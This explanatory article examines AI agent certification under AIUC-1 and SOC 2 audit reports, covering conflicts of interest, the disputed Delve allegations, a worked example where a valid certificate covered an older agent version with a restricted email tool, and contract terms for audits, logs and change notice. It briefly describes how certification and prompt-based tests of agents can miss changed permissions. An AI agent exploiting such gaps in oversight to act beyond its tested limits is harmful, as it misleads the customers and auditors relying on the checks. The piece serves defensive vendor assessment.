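Zeltser, a longtime security practitioner, raises three objections. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Finally, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible.

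The second objection also applies to SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, has reported warnings from accountants that a push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. The third objection is more specific to AIUC, and Zeltser considers it the most important. He compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it.

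AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives AIUC a reason not to certify weak agents, because it would bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on the size of the fee and AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose AIUC earns $40,000 from certifying a weak agent, and doing so raises the chance of a $1 million insured loss by five percentage points. If AIUC bears the whole loss, the expected cost is $50,000 and it would do better to refuse. If other insurers bear four-fifths of the loss, AIUC's expected cost is only $10,000 and it would profit from certifying the agent. When a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC risks only its reputation.

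AIUC could help settle the matter by publishing how many certified agents it insures, how much of each loss it bears, and how often it refuses or withdraws a certificate. Claims data would also help, although fewer losses among certified agents might only mean that careful vendors seek certificates. The evidence would be more convincing if certified agents with better test results later had fewer claims than other certified agents. Gathering it will take time, since AgentCertified dates the first policy backed by AIUC-1 to February 2026. Outside testers could provide a quicker check by repeating AIUC's tests on a random sample of certified agents and publishing the differences.

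The well-known organisations associated with AIUC-1 certificates are less independent of the standard than a buyer might assume. The Cloud Security Alliance contributes to AIUC-1 and lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry. When KPMG announced its agent's certification, it also said it would join the consortium that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder described a "broader assurance relationship" between KPMG and AIUC. These ties are not improper, but they give both organisations an interest in the standard.

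### The allegations against Delve

A 2026 dispute about SOC 2 reports showed how little some customers know about the documents they rely on. Delve, a startup, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other reviews. An anonymous whistleblower called "DeepDelver" accused it of selling fake compliance. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the main allegations are that audit conclusions were generated before the observation periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence on access reviews, logging or incident response. If this is accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing.

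Delve denies the claims. It told critics that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes the matter as disputed and still unfolding. A class action followed, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, but a lawsuit is only a further allegation.

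According to the same page, 493 of the 494 reports in the leak were nearly identical. Similar wording alone proves little, because auditors and software companies routinely reuse templates. A conclusion dated before the end of the period it covers would be much harder to explain. If auditors are responsible for the opinions, as Delve says, they would bear the blame for a bad report, but the report would be no more useful to a customer.

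Customers can check for themselves that the auditor signed the report after the observation period ended, that the system description matches the vendor's real product, and that the audit firm is licensed. The firm's latest peer review, in which other accountants inspect its work, is also worth requesting. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has issued guidance on SOC 2 risks for those reviewers. Mondaq also recommends asking questions when reports on dozens of organisations all show no incidents.

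### Reading the report

The law firm needs the full report, because a certificate or a badge on a website leaves out nearly everything it has to check. It can compare the report with its own log entries and settings in this order:

1. **Agent.** Find the product name and version. "The vendor's AI platform" is too vague to match with anything.
2. **Model.** Look for the exact model version, as well as the version of the agent.
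3. **Tools and permissions.** A test of an agent that could only draft emails is weak evidence about one that can send them.
4. **Data flows.** Check where client files go, and which companies the report excludes. SOC 2 reports can "carve out" suppliers, and the developer of the underlying model may be one of them.
5. **Period.** Note when testing ended. Vendors often cover the months since then with a "bridge letter", which is the vendor's own statement and not an auditor's.
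6. **The customer's duties.** SOC 2 reports list controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate. If the vendor assumes that customers restrict the addresses an agent can email, and the law firm never did, a favourable opinion won't help it.
7. **Exceptions.** These are the cases in which a control failed the auditor's test. They can appear in a report with a favourable overall opinion, so the firm has to read the test results. It should also note the sample sizes, since 25 approvals without an exception are compatible with a failure rate of about 11%.
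8. **Latest retest.** Zeltser advises buyers to request evidence from the most recent quarterly retest, because an AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The security company NCC Group recently assessed 72 claims about FIOR's AI gateway, a product that blocks unauthorised actions by agents. Its published report has the kind of detail customers should look for. It names version 26.2, identifies no unmet claims and raises one area of doubt, about accessibility. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that FIOR released that version on 12 November and announced the result four days later. Much of the assessment probably happened before the release, so a careful buyer would still ask whether the assessors tested the same build that customers received.

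### A valid certificate for a different version

Suppose the law firm's vendor received an AIUC-1 certificate on 2 March 2026 and released a new version of the document agent on 11 May. On 12 June, the day of the newspaper email, the certificate is still valid. The firm compares the audit report with its own records:

| Item | In the audit report | In use on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | document-agent 4.1.3 | document-agent 4.2.0 |
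| Model | The developer's January version | The developer's April version |
| Email tool | Version 6, approved addresses only | Version 7, any address |
| Data flows | Case folders on the vendor's servers | The same, plus an outside service that reads scanned letters |
| Evidence period | December to February | – |

The most important change is in the email tool. During the certification tests, the tool could send email only to a list of approved addresses, so no prompt could have made the agent email a stranger. The good result was evidence that the list worked. It provided almost no evidence about what the model would do without the list, and the agent was running without it in June.

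The vendor points out that AIUC retested the agent on 3 June, after the update. The firm asks for the results and finds that the tests used version 4.2.0, but in an account that still had the old list of addresses. The retest therefore covered the right agent and model but did not cover the changed permission. Nobody has reviewed the new data flow either, because the auditor won't return until the following year.

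The auditor's findings on how the vendor vets staff, encrypts files and controls access to its servers are still useful if those practices haven't changed. For the email tool, the firm needs a new test in which the agent can write to any address and every message goes to an inbox that the firm controls. Until then, the firm can restore the list at its own mail gateway.

The vendor in this example can truthfully say, "Our agent holds a current AIUC-1 certificate." A customer who asked only for the certificate would have no reason to doubt that it covered the agent in use.

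### Contract terms that keep the evidence current

In a survey of 261 compliance professionals, ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) found that 55% of financial firms had strengthened their checks on AI vendors, up from 43% a year earlier. Only 38% had a formal programme for testing AI outputs. Checks made before purchase go out of date when the vendor changes the agent, so the contract has to provide for new evidence. The time limits below are reasonable starting points for negotiation and don't come from any standard.

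| Term | What to include |
|---|---|
| Audit rights | The firm may appoint an auditor once a year and after any trigger in the next table. The auditor gets the harness code, traces, test runs and configuration history, and may interview engineers in private. |
| Log access | A live stream and a monthly export, with a list of required fields. The vendor keeps logs for at least 12 months, and the firm keeps its access for a year after the contract ends. |
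| Notice of changes | 14 days before a planned change to the model, tools, permissions, approval steps, data flows or logging. One working day after an emergency change, or after the vendor learns that its model provider has made one. |
| Incident notice | 24 hours after the vendor suspects that the agent sent data to the wrong party or skipped a required approval. The vendor preserves all related records immediately. |
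| Repairs | A written plan with dates, and evidence that each repair works. |
| Remedies | The firm may suspend the agent without paying for it, and may leave the contract if the vendor withholds records or notice. |

The firm could start its list of log fields with those required by HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security. The requirement covers the exact input, its time and origin, the user account, the exact output and the model version. The firm should add any fields its own rules depend on, such as tool arguments and approvals.

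The term on repairs is easy to forget. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* covers whether vendors must provide evidence that they have resolved an issue, and whether someone formally accepts the risk when a repair is delayed. An auditor's finding is of little use to the customer if the vendor can close it without showing that the problem was fixed.

A full audit after every update would be unaffordable, and vendors would never agree to it. The response should depend on what has changed:

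| Trigger | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New agent version with the same model, tools and permissions | Rerun the firm's own test tasks |
| New model | Rerun the tasks, add adversarial tests, and require approval of every external email until the results are in |
| New tool or wider permission for irreversible actions, or a weaker approval step | Test that action before the change goes live |
| Change to logging | Check the log fields again and match a week of entries with outside records |
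| Serious incident or failed retest | Outside audit of the controls involved |
| Lapsed or withdrawn certificate | Written explanation at once, and a full audit if the vendor has no replacement within 60 days |

The contract should specify who pays for audits. One fair arrangement is for the firm to pay for routine audits and the vendor to pay when an incident triggers the audit or the auditor finds a serious breach. Small customers of the same vendor can share an auditor if each agrees to which of its data the auditor may see.

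A small law firm probably won't get a large vendor to accept every term. If it has to choose, it should insist on notice of changes and access to logs, which are easy for the vendor to provide. With 14 days' notice of version 4.2.0, the firm would have known before 11 May that its agent would soon be able to email anyone, and it could have blocked unknown addresses at its own gateway.
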